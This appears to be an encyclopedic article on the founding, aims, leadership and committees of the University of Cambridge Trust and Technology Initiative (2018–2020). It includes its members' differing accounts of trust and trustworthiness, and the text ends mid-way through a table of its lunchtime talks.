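# The University of Cambridge Trust and Technology Initiative: founding, aims and leadership

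## How the Initiative was set up in 2018

The University of Cambridge Trust and Technology Initiative was a research network that studied trust, distrust and power in digital technology. It was based in the University's Department of Computer Science and Technology and also drew researchers from law, sociology, engineering, business and medicine. It launched publicly in September 2018 and was active until about the end of 2020. The committee lists in its essay collection, *Digital Future(s)* (2020), carry the dates 2018–2020, and the newest items on its news page are from December 2020.

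The Initiative called itself a "big tent" in its launch booklet, meaning that it brought together people who already held posts elsewhere in Cambridge and connected them with industry, government, civil society and the public. Its formal standing came from a University scheme for subjects that no single department covers.

### The University scheme behind it

Cambridge groups its faculties and departments into six Schools, two for the humanities and social sciences and one each for biology, clinical medicine, the physical sciences and technology. When a subject spans several Schools, none is the obvious one to pay for a coordinator or a programme of meetings. In 2009 the Research Policy Committee, which oversees research across the University, recognised that such projects might need central support. In a 2020 call for applications, the University explained that large cross-disciplinary themes,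 often on global problems, were taking up a growing share of the research funding on offer. A well-led initiative across Schools could help Cambridge compete for that money, raise its profile, attract leading researchers and start new collaborations.

The committee launched the Strategic Research Initiatives (SRI) scheme in 2010 and made further awards in 2011, 2013, 2017 and 2018. The University's Centre for Science and Policy, which connects researchers with policymakers, listed eight SRIs it had worked with, on subjects including neuroscience, synthetic biology, infectious diseases, energy, food security and big data (CSaP, 2017). Most were scientific or medical subjects relevant to policy. In a report on how universities use their public research funding, the Wellcome Trust cited the scheme as an example of best practice.

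Under the 2020 call, applicants first sent the committee a brief expression of interest, and the committee then invited the leaders of a few shortlisted proposals to write full applications. A successful group held SRI status for three years, subject to annual review. The University's general page on the scheme says that a group could renew its three-year term. Cambridge expected good SRIs to become Interdisciplinary Research Centres (IRCs), a longer-lasting status available after about six years, or two full terms. The first SRIs made that move in 2016, and by October 2020 the University had 12 IRCs and 4 SRIs.

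The University also had a separate category, the Strategic Research Network. An SRI was supposed to produce a shared plan for building research capacity and partnerships over the medium to long term, while a Network had the lighter task of linking academics and promoting their activities. The University's *Join the discussion*, an alumni page from autumn 2018, calls the Initiative a "strategic research network". This was probably loose wording. Although the organisers often called the Initiative a network in the ordinary sense, they gave its formal status as SRI, as did the University's news article of February 2018.

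The 2020 call offered £55,000 a year, or £165,000 over a full term. The University paid this from a central fund managed by the Research Policy Committee, and normally expected a group to spend it on a coordinator and some associated activities. The Initiative had a coordinator by its launch, which fits this pattern. However, the amount of its own award does not appear to have been published, and the terms may have been different when it applied. Funding on this scale could pay for meetings, publications and some of one person's time, but a research programme or other larger project would have needed outside grants.

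The date of the award is also uncertain, although the University's annual reports narrow it down. The *Cambridge University Reporter*'s *Annual Report of the General Board to the Council* (2017) covers the academic year 2016–17. In it the General Board, which is responsible for the University's academic policy, wrote that the Research Policy Committee had begun a process to set up three new SRIs, which were to start work in 2017–18, but did not name them. In its report for the following year, published in December 2018, the Board named only one new SRI, on reproduction, which was due to start in 2018–19. If that was the 2018 award, the Trust and Technology Initiative most likely came out of the 2017 round. This inference rests on two short passages, and the Research Policy Committee's papers would be the place to check both it and the sum awarded.

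### From award to launch

The Initiative had SRI status by 23 February 2018, when the University published *In tech we trust?*, an article about Cambridge research on machine learning and public confidence. It includes an interview with Jat Singh, a computer scientist who became one of the Initiative's two co-chairs. The article reported that Singh and his colleagues were "pleasantly surprised" by the enthusiasm for their new SRI, which already involved researchers from the sciences, technology and the humanities. Singh had worked with lawyers for several years, and two were about to join his department, which he said was "not the usual home for lawyers".

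The SRI was called Trustworthy Technologies at that point, but by July the organisers were calling it the Trust & Technology Initiative. The later name allows for a wider scope, covering both the systems that engineers might build and the people who rely on them or refuse to.

In July the Initiative also won its first known outside grant, from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, for a project on how different disciplines understand trust. Laura James, an engineer and entrepreneur who helped to establish the Initiative, announced the award in a blog post, *Trust and Technology*. She wrote that the Initiative's work had "started earlier this year", which agrees with the University's February article. Mozilla chose eight proposals from more than 115, according to Neowin's *Mozilla announces first round of funded research projects for 2018*. James's entry in Mozilla's own list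 of winners still has the name "Trustworthy Technologies Initiative", perhaps because she had applied before the name changed.

People working on public confidence in technology were busy in these months. In March 2018 the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, committed £5 million over five years to a new Ada Lovelace Institute, which would study the ethics of data, algorithms and artificial intelligence. The Foundation cited the public debate over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy accused of misusing data from Facebook. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's global turnover. In response, the University of Cambridge let students remove their names from the examination results that it traditionally posts outside the Senate-House, and more than a third did so. The British government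 was also setting up a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. In a speech at techUK's Digital Ethics Summit, the minister Margot James presented the Centre as part of the answer to a year in which public trust in the handling of data had "taken a hit".

The Initiative therefore entered a field that was growing quickly. In her talk at the launch, Laura James welcomed the GDPR and the many new centres for data and ethics, but called such responses "incremental" and said that the Initiative would look at the structures behind the technology.

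### The launch at Robinson College

The launch took place at Robinson College, Cambridge, on the afternoon and evening of Thursday 20 September 2018. The programme, the Trust & Technology Initiative's *Trust & Technology Launch Event* (2018), and the University's advance notice both give the September date. The Corsham Institute's *Trust and Technology* (2018), a podcast episode with interviews about the Initiative, independently supports it, as it came out on 21 September with a description that put the launch in "this week". The text of James's talk, *Launching the Trust & Technology Initiative* (2018), begins by placing the launch "last week", but it is on a blog page from November 2018. James probably wrote her introduction in late September and posted or reposted it some weeks later.

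The organisers divided the programme into three sessions:

| Session | Time | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and systems | 14:00–15:10 | Simon Moore (10 minutes); Jon Crowcroft, Paul Larcey and Laura James (10 minutes each); Ross Anderson (25 minutes) |
| Society and technology | 15:30–17:05 | Ella McPherson (10 minutes); Danny Sriskandarajah (45 minutes); Rosie Saffell, Rikke Amundsen, Marcus Tomalin, Kate Green, Jacopo Domenicucci and Tanja Schomann (1 minute each); Beth Singler, Rune Nyrup and Anne Alexander (30 minutes between them) |
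| Law and policy | 17:35–18:55 | Jat Singh (10 minutes); Nicky Buckley, Guy Cohen and Fraser McArthur (25 minutes between them); Malavika Jayaram (45 minutes) |

A member of the Initiative's executive team opened each session. Moore, the other co-chair, who designs secure computer hardware, opened the session on technology. McPherson, a sociologist who studies digital media and human rights, opened the next one, on society, and Singh, whose research combines computing and law, then opened the one on policy.

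The longest slots went to two guests from outside Cambridge. Sriskandarajah was Secretary General of CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society organisations, and sat on a United Nations panel on digital cooperation. Jayaram came from the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society at Harvard University. Together they had 90 minutes, more than a third of the time in the three sessions, which was a generous share for an event meant to introduce a Cambridge network. Neither spoke in the session on technology. Ross Anderson, a professor of security engineering, gave the longest talk by a Cambridge academic, at 25 minutes.

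The organisers also made room for early-career researchers. The University had promised short talks by "up-and-coming researchers" in its registration notice, *Trust & Technology Initiative Launch*, and these included six one-minute talks in the session on society. In the session on law and policy, Buckley shared her slot with Cohen and McArthur, Policy Fellows of the Centre for Science and Policy, who gave the audience a view from outside the University. The Centre's fellowships bring people who work on policy to Cambridge to put their questions to researchers. Two breaks of up to half an hour each and a drinks reception left a good part of the six hours for conversation, and James urged her listeners to use the breaks to talk to people they would not usually meet.

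The advance notice listed Nigel Houlden, Head of Technology Policy at the Information Commissioner's Office, as a confirmed speaker, but he does not appear in the programme. The Office enforces data protection law in Britain, and its view would have been of interest because the GDPR had taken effect only four months earlier. Houlden may have withdrawn before the final programme, or he may have spoken without a listed slot. The notice alone is weak evidence that he took part.

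Before the event, the organisers had also asked Cambridge researchers for their thoughts on trust and technology, and they printed the replies in the launch booklet. Most of the fifteen contributions are a page or two long and come from people in or close to the Initiative, including Moore, Singh, McPherson and James. One fills more than twenty pages with excerpts from the Reith Lectures, an annual series of talks on BBC radio, which the philosopher Onora O'Neill gave in 2002 on the supposed crisis of trust in public life. James had already drawn on O'Neill's work in July, when criticising the way technologists talk about trust.

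## What the Initiative meant to do, and how its leaders understood trust

The launch booklet also contains the Initiative's first full statement of its purpose. In it the Trust & Technology Initiative set out three aims:

- to study how trust and distrust work around internet technologies, society and power
- to inform the trustworthy design and governance of new technology while it is still in research and development
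- to promote informed, critical voices that support people, communities and institutions as technology spreads through society

The Initiative also set itself five functions: to connect researchers interested in the subject, start new joint projects, build capacity and pass on knowledge, influence research and policy agendas in Britain and abroad, and help outside partners connect with the University. The list did not include doing its own research, which fits the modest funding the University gave to SRIs.

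The organisers called the Initiative "unique" because it would consider the social effects and governance of technology at the research stage. Engineers can change a design more easily before companies have built on it. But a new technology's effects are hard to predict, and by the time they are clear it is often too late to change them, a problem scholars call the Collingridge dilemma. Jess Whittlestone and Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, discussed this dilemma in the Initiative's 2020 essay collection. They suggested looking 5 to 15 years ahead, when current research still offers some guidance and there is still time to prepare.

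In its second booklet, the Trust & Technology Initiative (2019) repeated the aims and functions word for word. In the 2020 collection, the organisers no longer listed the study of trust and distrust as a separate aim, although the nature of trust remained among their themes. They wrote that they were then most engaged with the social implications of AI and with "organisational dominance, power and responsibility in the digital space". They also left out the ambition to influence policy agendas, and described a forum whose activity followed its members' interests.

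This narrowing was only partial. Essays in the same collection cover subjects including an online crime market, noisy sensors and environmental data gathered by citizens, so members evidently remained free to write about what they liked. The Initiative's home page, *A network around trust, technology, society and power*, kept the 2018 wording. In its online introduction to the essays, the Initiative listed its themes as technology and society, technical foundations, and applications in areas such as transport and healthcare, without singling out AI or dominant companies.

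### James on use, distrust and power

Laura James explained in her talk *Launching the Trust & Technology Initiative* why the organisers wanted to study distrust as well as trust. "Do not mistake use for trust," she said. Companies like to count their users because it is easy, but the number shows little about what those users believe. She described an event at which nearly everyone seemed to agree that the Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker, listened all the time and reported everything to Amazon. About half of them had one at home anyway, and used it to play music or time their cooking. Similarly, she said, she might file her taxes on a government website without trusting the government or the website.

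James also rejected the assumption that more trust is always better. In *Trust and Technology*, her blog post of July 2018, she compared technology with democracy, where voters often distrust politicians, and institutions have checks and balances for that reason. Yet in the same post she called trust in technology "essential" for a good internet. The two positions are consistent if she meant trust in systems that deserve it. She hoped that a better understanding of trust would help people rely more on trustworthy systems and detect untrustworthy ones. In *Talking about trust*, an essay on the Initiative's website, she defined trustworthiness as being honest, competent and reliable, and called it "a more valuable concept than trust".

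In the launch talk, James argued that people's worries about privacy, hate speech, unfair machine learning and job losses all stemmed from the power of a small set of corporations. She gave examples of technology harming vulnerable people. Some warehouse workers, whose employers monitored their performance digitally, wore adult nappies because they could not take toilet breaks, and domestic abusers used phones and connected devices to control their victims.

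These examples support James's argument unevenly. The warehouse workers are under a company's power, but an abuser's power over a partner does not come from a technology corporation, even if careless design makes the abuse easier. James argued more convincingly that business models and incentives limit what an ethical engineer can change from inside a company. She wanted researchers to consider new forms of ownership, a larger role for the public sector, and measures of success based on human experience instead of user growth.

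### The Mozilla project

Mozilla gave James a grant for a project with a more modest aim. When the organisers talked to researchers around Cambridge, they found that people from different disciplines misunderstood each other's basic ideas about trust, which made joint work harder. James planned to survey the research and then produce "lively and accessible materials" on trust, distrust, mistrust and trustworthiness, using examples from people's experiences. Her topics included conspiracy theories, confidence tricks, open-source communities and the difficulty of translating words like "trust" and "confidence" between languages. In *Trust and Technology* she promised to ask others for feedback on drafts and to publish everything under an open licence.

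The materials would illustrate the different meanings of trust so that engineers, policymakers and social scientists could recognise them in each other's work. She did not intend to produce a universal definition, which she wrote was impossible because cultures and communities experience trust so differently.

James probably did not finish the materials. The Initiative's website was still online in April 2024, and the only item in its full menu related to the project was *Talking about trust*, an essay that is largely a shorter version of the July announcement. James may have published something elsewhere, such as on her own blog, but no finished guide or set of case studies is known.

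### Different accounts of trustworthiness

In the Reith Lecture excerpts in the Initiative's launch booklet, Onora O'Neill argued that people need trust only where they lack guarantees or proofs. Institutions try to supply guarantees by adding checks, such as auditors to inspect accounts, but then someone has to trust the auditors. Since trust cannot be eliminated, O'Neill wanted people to place it in those who deserve it.

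She doubted that more openness would help them do so. She saw deception as the main threat to trust, and thought an institution could publish a great deal and still mislead. In her view, people need information they can trace to its source and check. She was equally sceptical of accountability through targets and league tables, which had pushed schools towards easier examinations and hospitals towards operations that shortened waiting lists. She proposed "intelligent accountability", in which institutions explain their work to independent judges with enough time and experience to assess it.

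O'Neill also proposed a test of whether people trust something, and it gives a different result from James's. If people could easily avoid a product but kept using it, O'Neill took this as better evidence of trust than anything they told pollsters. If they have no choice, their behaviour is poor evidence either way. An essay in the 2019 booklet, by the Initiative's coordinator Jennifer Cobbe, includes an example of people who may have had no choice. The Canadian town of Innisfil had hired Uber to provide public transport in place of local buses, so a resident who took an Uber there might have had no other way to travel. Nobody needs an Amazon Echo, however, so by O'Neill's test the owners in James's story trusted Amazon more than they admitted.

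Richard Dent, a Cambridge sociology researcher, suggested in the launch booklet that people keep using companies they distrust because switching is too much trouble, or because they never see the harm done with their data. An Echo is easy to unplug, so unseen harm is the likelier explanation in that case. A simple count of users also misses people who take a middle course between trusting a company and leaving it. John Naughton, a historian of the internet, cited a survey in the 2019 booklet in which 69% of Americans still used Facebook, but 54% of adult users had changed their privacy settings after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

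#### Moore: secure hardware

Simon Moore considers a computer trustworthy if it runs software as the programmer intended, even under attack. One common attack uses a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data and corrupts the memory beyond it. Moore wrote in the 2019 booklet that engineers had documented this problem by 1972, but modern systems were still vulnerable. His group's analysis suggested that much of the affected software was sound as written, but became vulnerable when a compiler translated it into machine code and lost information about how the programmer had meant to arrange the data.

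CHERI, a processor design that Cambridge developed with SRI International in California, preserves more of the programmer's intentions so that the hardware can enforce them. It also helps software run in separate compartments, each with only the access it needs for its task. Moore's example was a web browser, which normally gives each tab its own compartment. Once about thirty tabs are open, some have to share, so a Facebook page could interfere with online banking. Moore wanted hardware efficient enough to give every image on a page its own compartment.

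This required changes to both hardware and software, and companies specialising in one had little reason to move first. Moore therefore looked to public money. In the 2020 collection he described a British programme with £70 million from the government and £117 million from industry, under which the chip designer Arm was building Morello, a platform for testing CHERI. He also reported a Microsoft researcher's conclusion that CHERI would have mitigated over 70% of the vulnerabilities in the company's software over ten years. This figure is a retrospective estimate, reported by someone promoting his own technology.

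The work has continued since the Initiative went quiet. Cambridge is a founder of the CHERI Alliance, whose profile of it, *University of Cambridge*, describes the technology as being deployed with industrial and academic partners. The profile is undated and names no products, so it is weak evidence of how widely companies were using CHERI in 2025 or 2026.

#### Singh: legal accountability

Jat Singh was concerned that when a system fails, people harmed by it may be unable to find out which company is responsible, because several may have supplied its parts. In the launch booklet he described a research group of lawyers and computer scientists who would look for technical answers to legal problems and ask whether the law suited new technology.

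By the 2020 collection this had led to a more specific proposal, called reviewability. Singh took the idea from administrative law, which governs how public bodies make decisions. He wanted organisations to keep records of the whole process around an algorithm, while many other researchers were trying to explain its inner workings. The records would cover the period before anyone commissioned the system, as well as its design, use and consequences, so that a regulator or court could see who had decided what. He accepted that information was not enough, since someone must also be able to act on it.

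Singh, Cobbe and their colleague M. S. A. Lee set out the full framework in a 2021 conference paper. In the essay, it is still a proposal, and no organisation is described as having tried it. Only later evidence could show whether regulators or companies had adopted it by 2025 or 2026.

#### McPherson and Naughton: credibility and business models

Ella McPherson studied how human rights investigators decide whom to believe. Checking a stranger's testimony takes time, so they look for shortcuts, such as the blue badge that Twitter then gave to verified accounts. But in 2018 Twitter reserved the badge for accounts "of public interest", typically those of people in fields like politics, entertainment and sport. In the launch booklet, McPherson warned that such technologies reflect someone's idea of what a credible person looks like and exclude people who do not fit it.

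She also noticed that technology can replace trust. Parents who once had to trust their child to walk home from school could now follow the child's phone on a map. Some human rights investigators avoided digital tools because they feared that, without meeting witnesses face to face, they would merely be extracting information from them. McPherson thought the loss of trust mattered where trust was good for a society, though she added that it is not always good.

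In the same booklet, Naughton argued that sound technology may still be untrustworthy because of the company behind it. His example was Onavo Protect, a virtual private network (VPN) owned by Facebook. People use VPNs to protect their traffic on public wifi, and Facebook promised that the app would keep users and their data safe. But the app sent their traffic through Facebook's servers, which recorded the apps and websites they opened. In August 2018 Apple decided that this broke its rules on data use, and the app was removed from Apple's store.

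Facebook had disclosed the data collection in Onavo's terms and conditions, which Naughton suspected few ordinary users would have understood. The case fits O'Neill's argument well because the company was formally open, but its users could still easily misunderstand what the product was for.

### The example of an automated grading system

In the summer of 2020, British students protested against grades that an algorithm had helped to decide. Singh used the protest to open his 2020 essay, but none of these writers analysed the system in detail. Applied to a grading system of this kind, their arguments lead to different questions:

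| Writer | Question for the exam board |
|---|---|
| O'Neill | Can students, or independent experts on their behalf, check how the board reached a grade? |
| Moore | Could an attacker use a flaw in the software to change the results? |
| Singh | Who ordered and approved the system, what data and tests did they use, and who is responsible for mistakes? |
| McPherson | What does the board accept as a sign of ability, and which students cannot show it? |
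| Naughton | Who supplied the system, and what do they gain from it? |

All of these questions are about whether the system deserves trust, and a publicity campaign to reassure students would answer none of them. A good answer to one may not help with another. Moore's processor would protect an unfair formula from interference and run it as written. A public body could own the system and keep full records of it, but still favour students from schools with strong past results if the system's designers treated a school's history as a sign of credibility.

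O'Neill and Singh would probably disagree about the records. O'Neill complained that constant record-keeping took teachers and doctors away from their real work and encouraged them to protect themselves. Singh could reasonably reply that he wanted only the information that supports meaningful scrutiny. But the board would still have to choose what to record and might leave out what embarrassed it. Independent reviewers with a right to see everything would be a stronger safeguard.

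Julian Huppert, a former MP for Cambridge, had tried something close to this and described it in the 2020 collection. DeepMind Health, part of the AI company DeepMind, appointed him and eight others to review its work. They could see anything except confidential patient data, publish what they liked, and spend a budget on their own investigations. They had an outside firm inspect the security of a hospital app, including its code, and published the firm's full report, which identified a handful of minor failings.

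Huppert thought the reviewers had improved the company's conduct but had not managed to show that it was trustworthy. The press sometimes treated their criticisms as hints of something worse, and the public had no particular reason to trust the reviewers either. The reviewers had signed no confidentiality agreements, so they could not learn about some matters at Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company. The arrangement ended after two and a half years, when a reorganisation closed DeepMind Health. This is one case, told by the panel's own chair, but it suggests that even unusually open scrutiny may take many years to earn trust.

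### Kroeger's objection

Frens Kroeger, a trust researcher at Coventry University, made a more basic criticism of much writing on trust and technology in the essay that opens the 2020 collection. He argued that authors often put "trust" in the title and then wrote about something else, such as security, risk or how many people used a product. Like James, he pointed out that people can adopt a technology without fully trusting it. He had helped compile a bibliography on trust in AI for the Partnership on AI, an organisation of companies and research groups, and found that most of the papers had almost nothing to do with one another.

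His remedy was to ask "who trusts what, and in what respect?" A passenger in a self-driving car may trust it to avoid a crash but not to keep travel data private, while a cyclist beside it cares about a different kind of safety. When an algorithm sets grades, some students may distrust the data behind it, and others may suspect the authorities of using the algorithm to make a political choice look objective. Better data would satisfy only the first group of students.

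James's refusal to define trust is compatible with Kroeger's request that each author say which kind of trust they were discussing, since Kroeger did not ask for a universal definition either. James's examples might have shown readers how many kinds there are, but they would not have made anyone choose between them. Moore's essays show why that choice matters, because he largely uses "trustworthy" to mean secure against attack. This is sensible for a processor, but it is also one of the substitutions Kroeger warned about.

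According to Kroeger, people look for ability, benevolence and integrity in someone they trust. James's definition of trustworthiness includes competence, honesty and reliability, but nothing that clearly corresponds to benevolence. The omission matters in cases like Onavo. The app may have worked reliably, and its terms disclosed what it collected, but it served Facebook's interests at the expense of the people who had installed it for protection.

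## Who led the Initiative, and which departments took part

Simon Moore and Jat Singh co-chaired the Initiative, which had no director. Both worked in the Department of Computer Science and Technology. Moore was a professor of computer engineering and the senior member of the Computer Architecture research group. Singh held a research fellowship from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funding body, and had just formed his research group, Compliant and Accountable Systems.

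Singh had worked in fields with strict rules on information. In his University of Cambridge staff profile, *Jat Singh*, he writes that he ran a medical IT startup and that much of his commercial work was for health services and courts. He had also studied some law. By the launch, he sat on advisory councils for the British government and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms.

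### The executive committee

In its launch booklet, the Trust & Technology Initiative listed an "executive team" of five: Moore, Singh, Jennifer Cobbe, Laura James and Ella McPherson. In the second booklet, it called the group the Executive Committee and left out James. The list in the 2020 essay collection has six names, but it covers everyone who served between 2018 and 2020, so the committee had not necessarily grown.

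McPherson was the only person on any of these lists from outside Computer Science and Technology. She was a lecturer in the sociology of new media and digital technology, and co-directed Cambridge's Centre of Governance and Human Rights. She also led The Whistle, an EU-funded academic startup that aimed to help people collect and verify evidence of human rights abuses. The Trust & Technology Initiative's contact page lists a member from Sociology on both the executive and steering committees. This is probably McPherson, although the booklets do not list her as a steering member.

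One department supplied four of the five executive members in 2018 and three of the four in 2019, so the Initiative depended heavily on it. The other departments took part mainly through the steering committee and the wider network.

### James and the founding

There is no known official list of founders. James's part in setting up the Initiative is the best documented, but much of the evidence comes from her. In a July 2018 blog post, *what I'm working on in 2018*, she called it "the new initiative I'm getting off the ground". She had spent several months finding Cambridge research on trust, power and technology and looking for possible projects. The Software Sustainability Institute's later profile, *Laura James*, lists "establishing" the Initiative among her recent roles.

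In the 2020 collection, the Trust & Technology Initiative described her part more modestly, saying that she "helped to establish" it in 2018 and supported it part time during its first year. This fits the other evidence better, since Singh was already speaking publicly about the SRI in February 2018 and Cobbe was probably its coordinator by March. Singh and Moore would have been the natural applicants for SRI status, but no known document names who applied.

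James was Entrepreneur in Residence at the department and had worked in technology for nearly twenty years. At AT&T Labs she had prototyped a badge inspired by *Star Trek* that recorded 30 seconds of video when its wearer hit it. She said in *Launching the Trust & Technology Initiative* that the badge never became a product, partly because the research unit closed in the dotcom crash. She later held senior posts at AlertMe, which made connected devices for the home, and at Evi, an AI startup. According to *Laura James*, her profile at the Centre for Science and Policy, Amazon bought Evi and turned it into Alexa, the assistant in the Amazon Echo, which she discussed in her launch talk.

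She had also tried to improve the industry from outside, setting up a Responsible Technology programme in 2017 at Doteveryone, a British think tank. Its staff considered a "trustmark", a label for responsible products, and tested parts of the idea with startups. They found that even well-meaning companies benefited from a structure that made them look beyond their main concern, such as privacy. Doteveryone dropped the trustmark and began developing a toolkit for small companies.

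James does not seem to have planned a long stay at the Initiative. In the July post she wrote that she wanted to build emerging technologies again when the right opportunity appeared, and would be "a connector and catalyst and translator a little longer". She is not on the 2019 committee list, which is consistent with the Initiative's statement that she worked for it during the first year.

### The coordinators

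Cobbe, the first known coordinator, had a doctorate in law from Queen's University Belfast on internet surveillance by companies and states. She worked in Singh's research group and was probably one of the two lawyers he was expecting in February 2018. The other may have been Heleen Janssen, a former adviser at the Dutch interior ministry. Janssen arrived in 2018, according to the Compliant and Accountable Systems Group's *Team* page.

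Cobbe probably became coordinator at least six months before the launch. In March 2018 she wrote *The problem isn’t just Cambridge Analytica or Facebook* for the political website openDemocracy. The author's note in a reprint describes her as co-ordinator of the "Trustworthy Technologies" SRI, the Initiative's earlier name. Her author page on openDemocracy has the same description, and her page at The New York Review of Books has a similar one. Editors can change such notes later, but they are unlikely to have added a name that the organisers had stopped using by July.

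In her April article for The New York Review of Books, *Reining in Big Data's Robber Barons*, Cobbe argued that the scandal was partly a distraction from a business model built on predicting and influencing people's behaviour. She proposed that companies match advertisements to the page a person is reading rather than to data about the person's past behaviour.

The 2018 and 2019 booklets list Cobbe as coordinator, but the Trust & Technology Initiative wrote in the 2020 collection that she coordinated its activities in "2019/2020". The editors may have recorded only her last academic year in the post, or the period when she did more of the work because James had left. The booklets are better evidence of when she started because they date from that time.

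Andrea Lorenz was coordinator in 2020, but the month she took over is uncertain. She had started as a scholar of the Middle Ages, moved into technology research for product development, and then worked in research support at universities. Cobbe was an active researcher while she was coordinator. Her Faculty of Law profile lists twelve papers with Singh published between July 2018 and December 2020.

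Other profiles don't reliably show when people held these posts. The *Team* page still lists Cobbe as coordinator, although it includes a researcher who left in December 2020 among the group's past members. The Centre for Human-Inspired AI's undated profile, *Jat Singh*, also calls Singh co-chair in the present tense. People often leave old roles in their biographies, so neither page shows that the Initiative was still active when the page was last edited.

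At least one other person, who has a staff page at the University of Cambridge, was a "Research Associate at the Trust and Technology Initiative". This person also taught a course on social media at the University of York. The staff page does not give the dates of the Initiative job or its funder.

### The steering committee

The steering committee had 12 members in 2018 and 15 in 2019, and the same 15 were listed in 2020. Each year's list includes short biographies but no record of what the committee decided or how often it met.

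| Department or centre | Members | Main subject | Booklets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Mathematics and Theoretical Physics | Adrian Kent | Quantum physics and cryptography | All |
| Behaviour and Health Research Unit | Theresa Marteau | Changing behaviour to improve health | 2018 |
| Bennett Institute for Public Policy | Tanya Filer | Government technology | 2019, 2020 |
| Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Law | David Erdos | Data protection law | All |
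| Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities | Anne Alexander, John Naughton | Digital humanities; history of the internet | All |
| Centre for Science and Policy | Robert Doubleday | Scientific advice and policy | All |
| Computer Science and Technology | Richard Clayton | Cybercrime | All |
| Engineering | Phillip Stanley-Marbell, Adrian Weller | Sensors and computing; machine learning | All |
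| Intellectual Forum, Jesus College | Julian Huppert | Science and technology policy | All |
| Judge Business School | Daniel Ralph | Operations research | All |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, then Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Jess Whittlestone | AI policy | 2019, 2020 |
| Medicine (Public Health and Primary Care in 2018) | Manj Sandhu | Genetics and epidemiology | All |
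| Psychology | Simone Schnall | Judgement and decision-making | 2019, 2020 |
| Sociology | Jennifer Gabrys | Environmental sensing and citizen data | 2019, 2020 |

Marteau left after the first list, and Filer, Gabrys, Schnall and Whittlestone joined. The new members studied government, society, human judgement and AI policy, so the changes strengthened the committee's social and policy side more than its engineering. The Initiative gave no reasons for the changes. Timing may partly explain why Gabrys joined later, since she took up her Cambridge chair only in October 2018, after the launch.

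This committee was much broader than the executive. It included people from the physical sciences, medicine, law and the social sciences, as one would expect of an SRI, and only Clayton came from the co-chairs' department.

The lists are good evidence that these people agreed to be associated with the Initiative, but they do not prove that a member's department contributed money or staff. People seem to have joined as individuals. By 2020 Sandhu was a professor at Imperial College London, but he was still listed under Cambridge's Department of Medicine. Whittlestone also stayed on the list when she moved from one Cambridge centre to another.

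Some members or their colleagues contributed work. Naughton, Weller and Filer wrote for the launch booklet, Filer before she joined the committee, and Huppert and Whittlestone wrote for the 2020 collection. Jennifer Daffron of the business school's Centre for Risk Studies, where Ralph was academic director, wrote an essay on Covid-19 and trust in digital systems. These essays are stronger evidence of participation than a name on a committee list, but neither shows financial support.

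Several members also had experience of government, which could help an organisation that hoped to influence policy. Huppert was a former MP, Clayton had advised a House of Lords committee on two inquiries into internet security, and Weller was on the board of the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. But they had built these connections through their own careers, so any influence they had on policy was not necessarily due to the Initiative.

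### The wider network

Researchers could take part without joining either committee. The Initiative's online directory lists Jacopo Domenicucci, a doctoral student in philosophy who had given one of the one-minute talks at the launch; Christopher Markou, a lecturer in law; and Matt Mahmoudi, a doctoral student in development studies. Researchers at the start of their careers could therefore join, as could some people whose departments had no seat on the steering committee.

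The humanities also took part through a special interest group on disinformation and media literacy. Its co-convener Rory Finnin, who taught Ukrainian studies, described it in the 2020 collection as a group within the SRI. His biography in the same collection calls it the University's group, so it is unclear how much control the Initiative had over it.

### Links to Cambridge's AI and existential risk centres

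Three steering members had ties to Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), or both. Both centres are concerned with the long-term effects of technology. CFI studies the opportunities and risks of AI, and CSER studies dangers that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation.

Weller's work at CFI was the closest to the Initiative's subject. In 2018 he led a project there on trust and transparency, and by 2020 he was its programme director for trust and society. The 2019 booklet also lists him as an adviser to CSER. Outside Cambridge, he was programme director for AI at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, where Singh was a fellow.

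Whittlestone was a research associate at CFI in 2019 and had moved to CSER by 2020. At CFI she was interested in how policymakers and the public could come to trust AI to an appropriate degree, without false impressions of its abilities or risks. Her biography in the 2020 collection focuses more on what people could do now to make AI safe in the long term.

Kent's connection was looser, since he sat on CSER's scientific advisory board but did his own research in quantum physics. He helped start a field of cryptography that gives users guarantees of security even if a malicious supplier designed their equipment. This work is relevant to the Initiative's interests because it reduces how much users have to trust the manufacturer.

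The research directory on the Initiative's website also lists three AI projects at these centres. One, on trust and society, was at CFI, and the other two, on AI's future and its medium-term effects, were joint projects of CFI and CSER. The directory also includes groups and centres with their own leaders, such as the Centre for Risk Studies, so a listing does not mean that the Initiative ran or paid for a project. The directory and the committee lists show personal links and shared interests, but no formal partnership.

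### Positions in 2026

Singh is now a research professor at Cambridge and a professor at the University of Duisburg-Essen, through the German research centre RC-Trust. RC-Trust's *Prof. Jat Singh* lists the subject of his German chair as the accountability of data science and security systems. He leads the Compliant and Accountable Systems group at both universities.

Cobbe is an associate professor in law and technology in Cambridge's Faculty of Law. She and Singh have continued to work together, and in October 2025 they published a paper with three colleagues on how record-keeping shapes the oversight of algorithms. The subject is close to the proposal for reviewability they developed while running the Initiative.

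The current posts of the other two are less certain because the sources are undated. The Initiative's directory lists Moore as Professor of Computer Engineering. James's profile at Cambridge Global Food Systems lists her as chief technology officer of the Online Progressive Engagement Network and still as Entrepreneur in Residence at Cambridge, but she may have left either post since.

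## What the Initiative did, and what happened after 2020

With a budget that covered little more than a coordinator, the Initiative mostly organised talks and discussion groups and published essays. The surviving notices list the dates and speakers of many events but contain almost nothing about what people said or how many came.

### Lunchtime talks and the 2019 symposium

In October 2018, a month after the launch, the Initiative started a series of informal lunchtime talks at the Cambridge Brew House, a pub in the city centre. Each lasted an hour, and anyone could attend. Talks.cam's *Trust & Technology Initiative events*, a page on the University's listings site, includes seven:

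| Date | Speaker | Department or organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2018 | Alice Hutchings | Computer Science and Technology |
| 20 November 2018 | Simon Schaffer | History and Philosophy of Science |
| 29 January 2019 | Jon Crowcroft | Computer Science and Technology |
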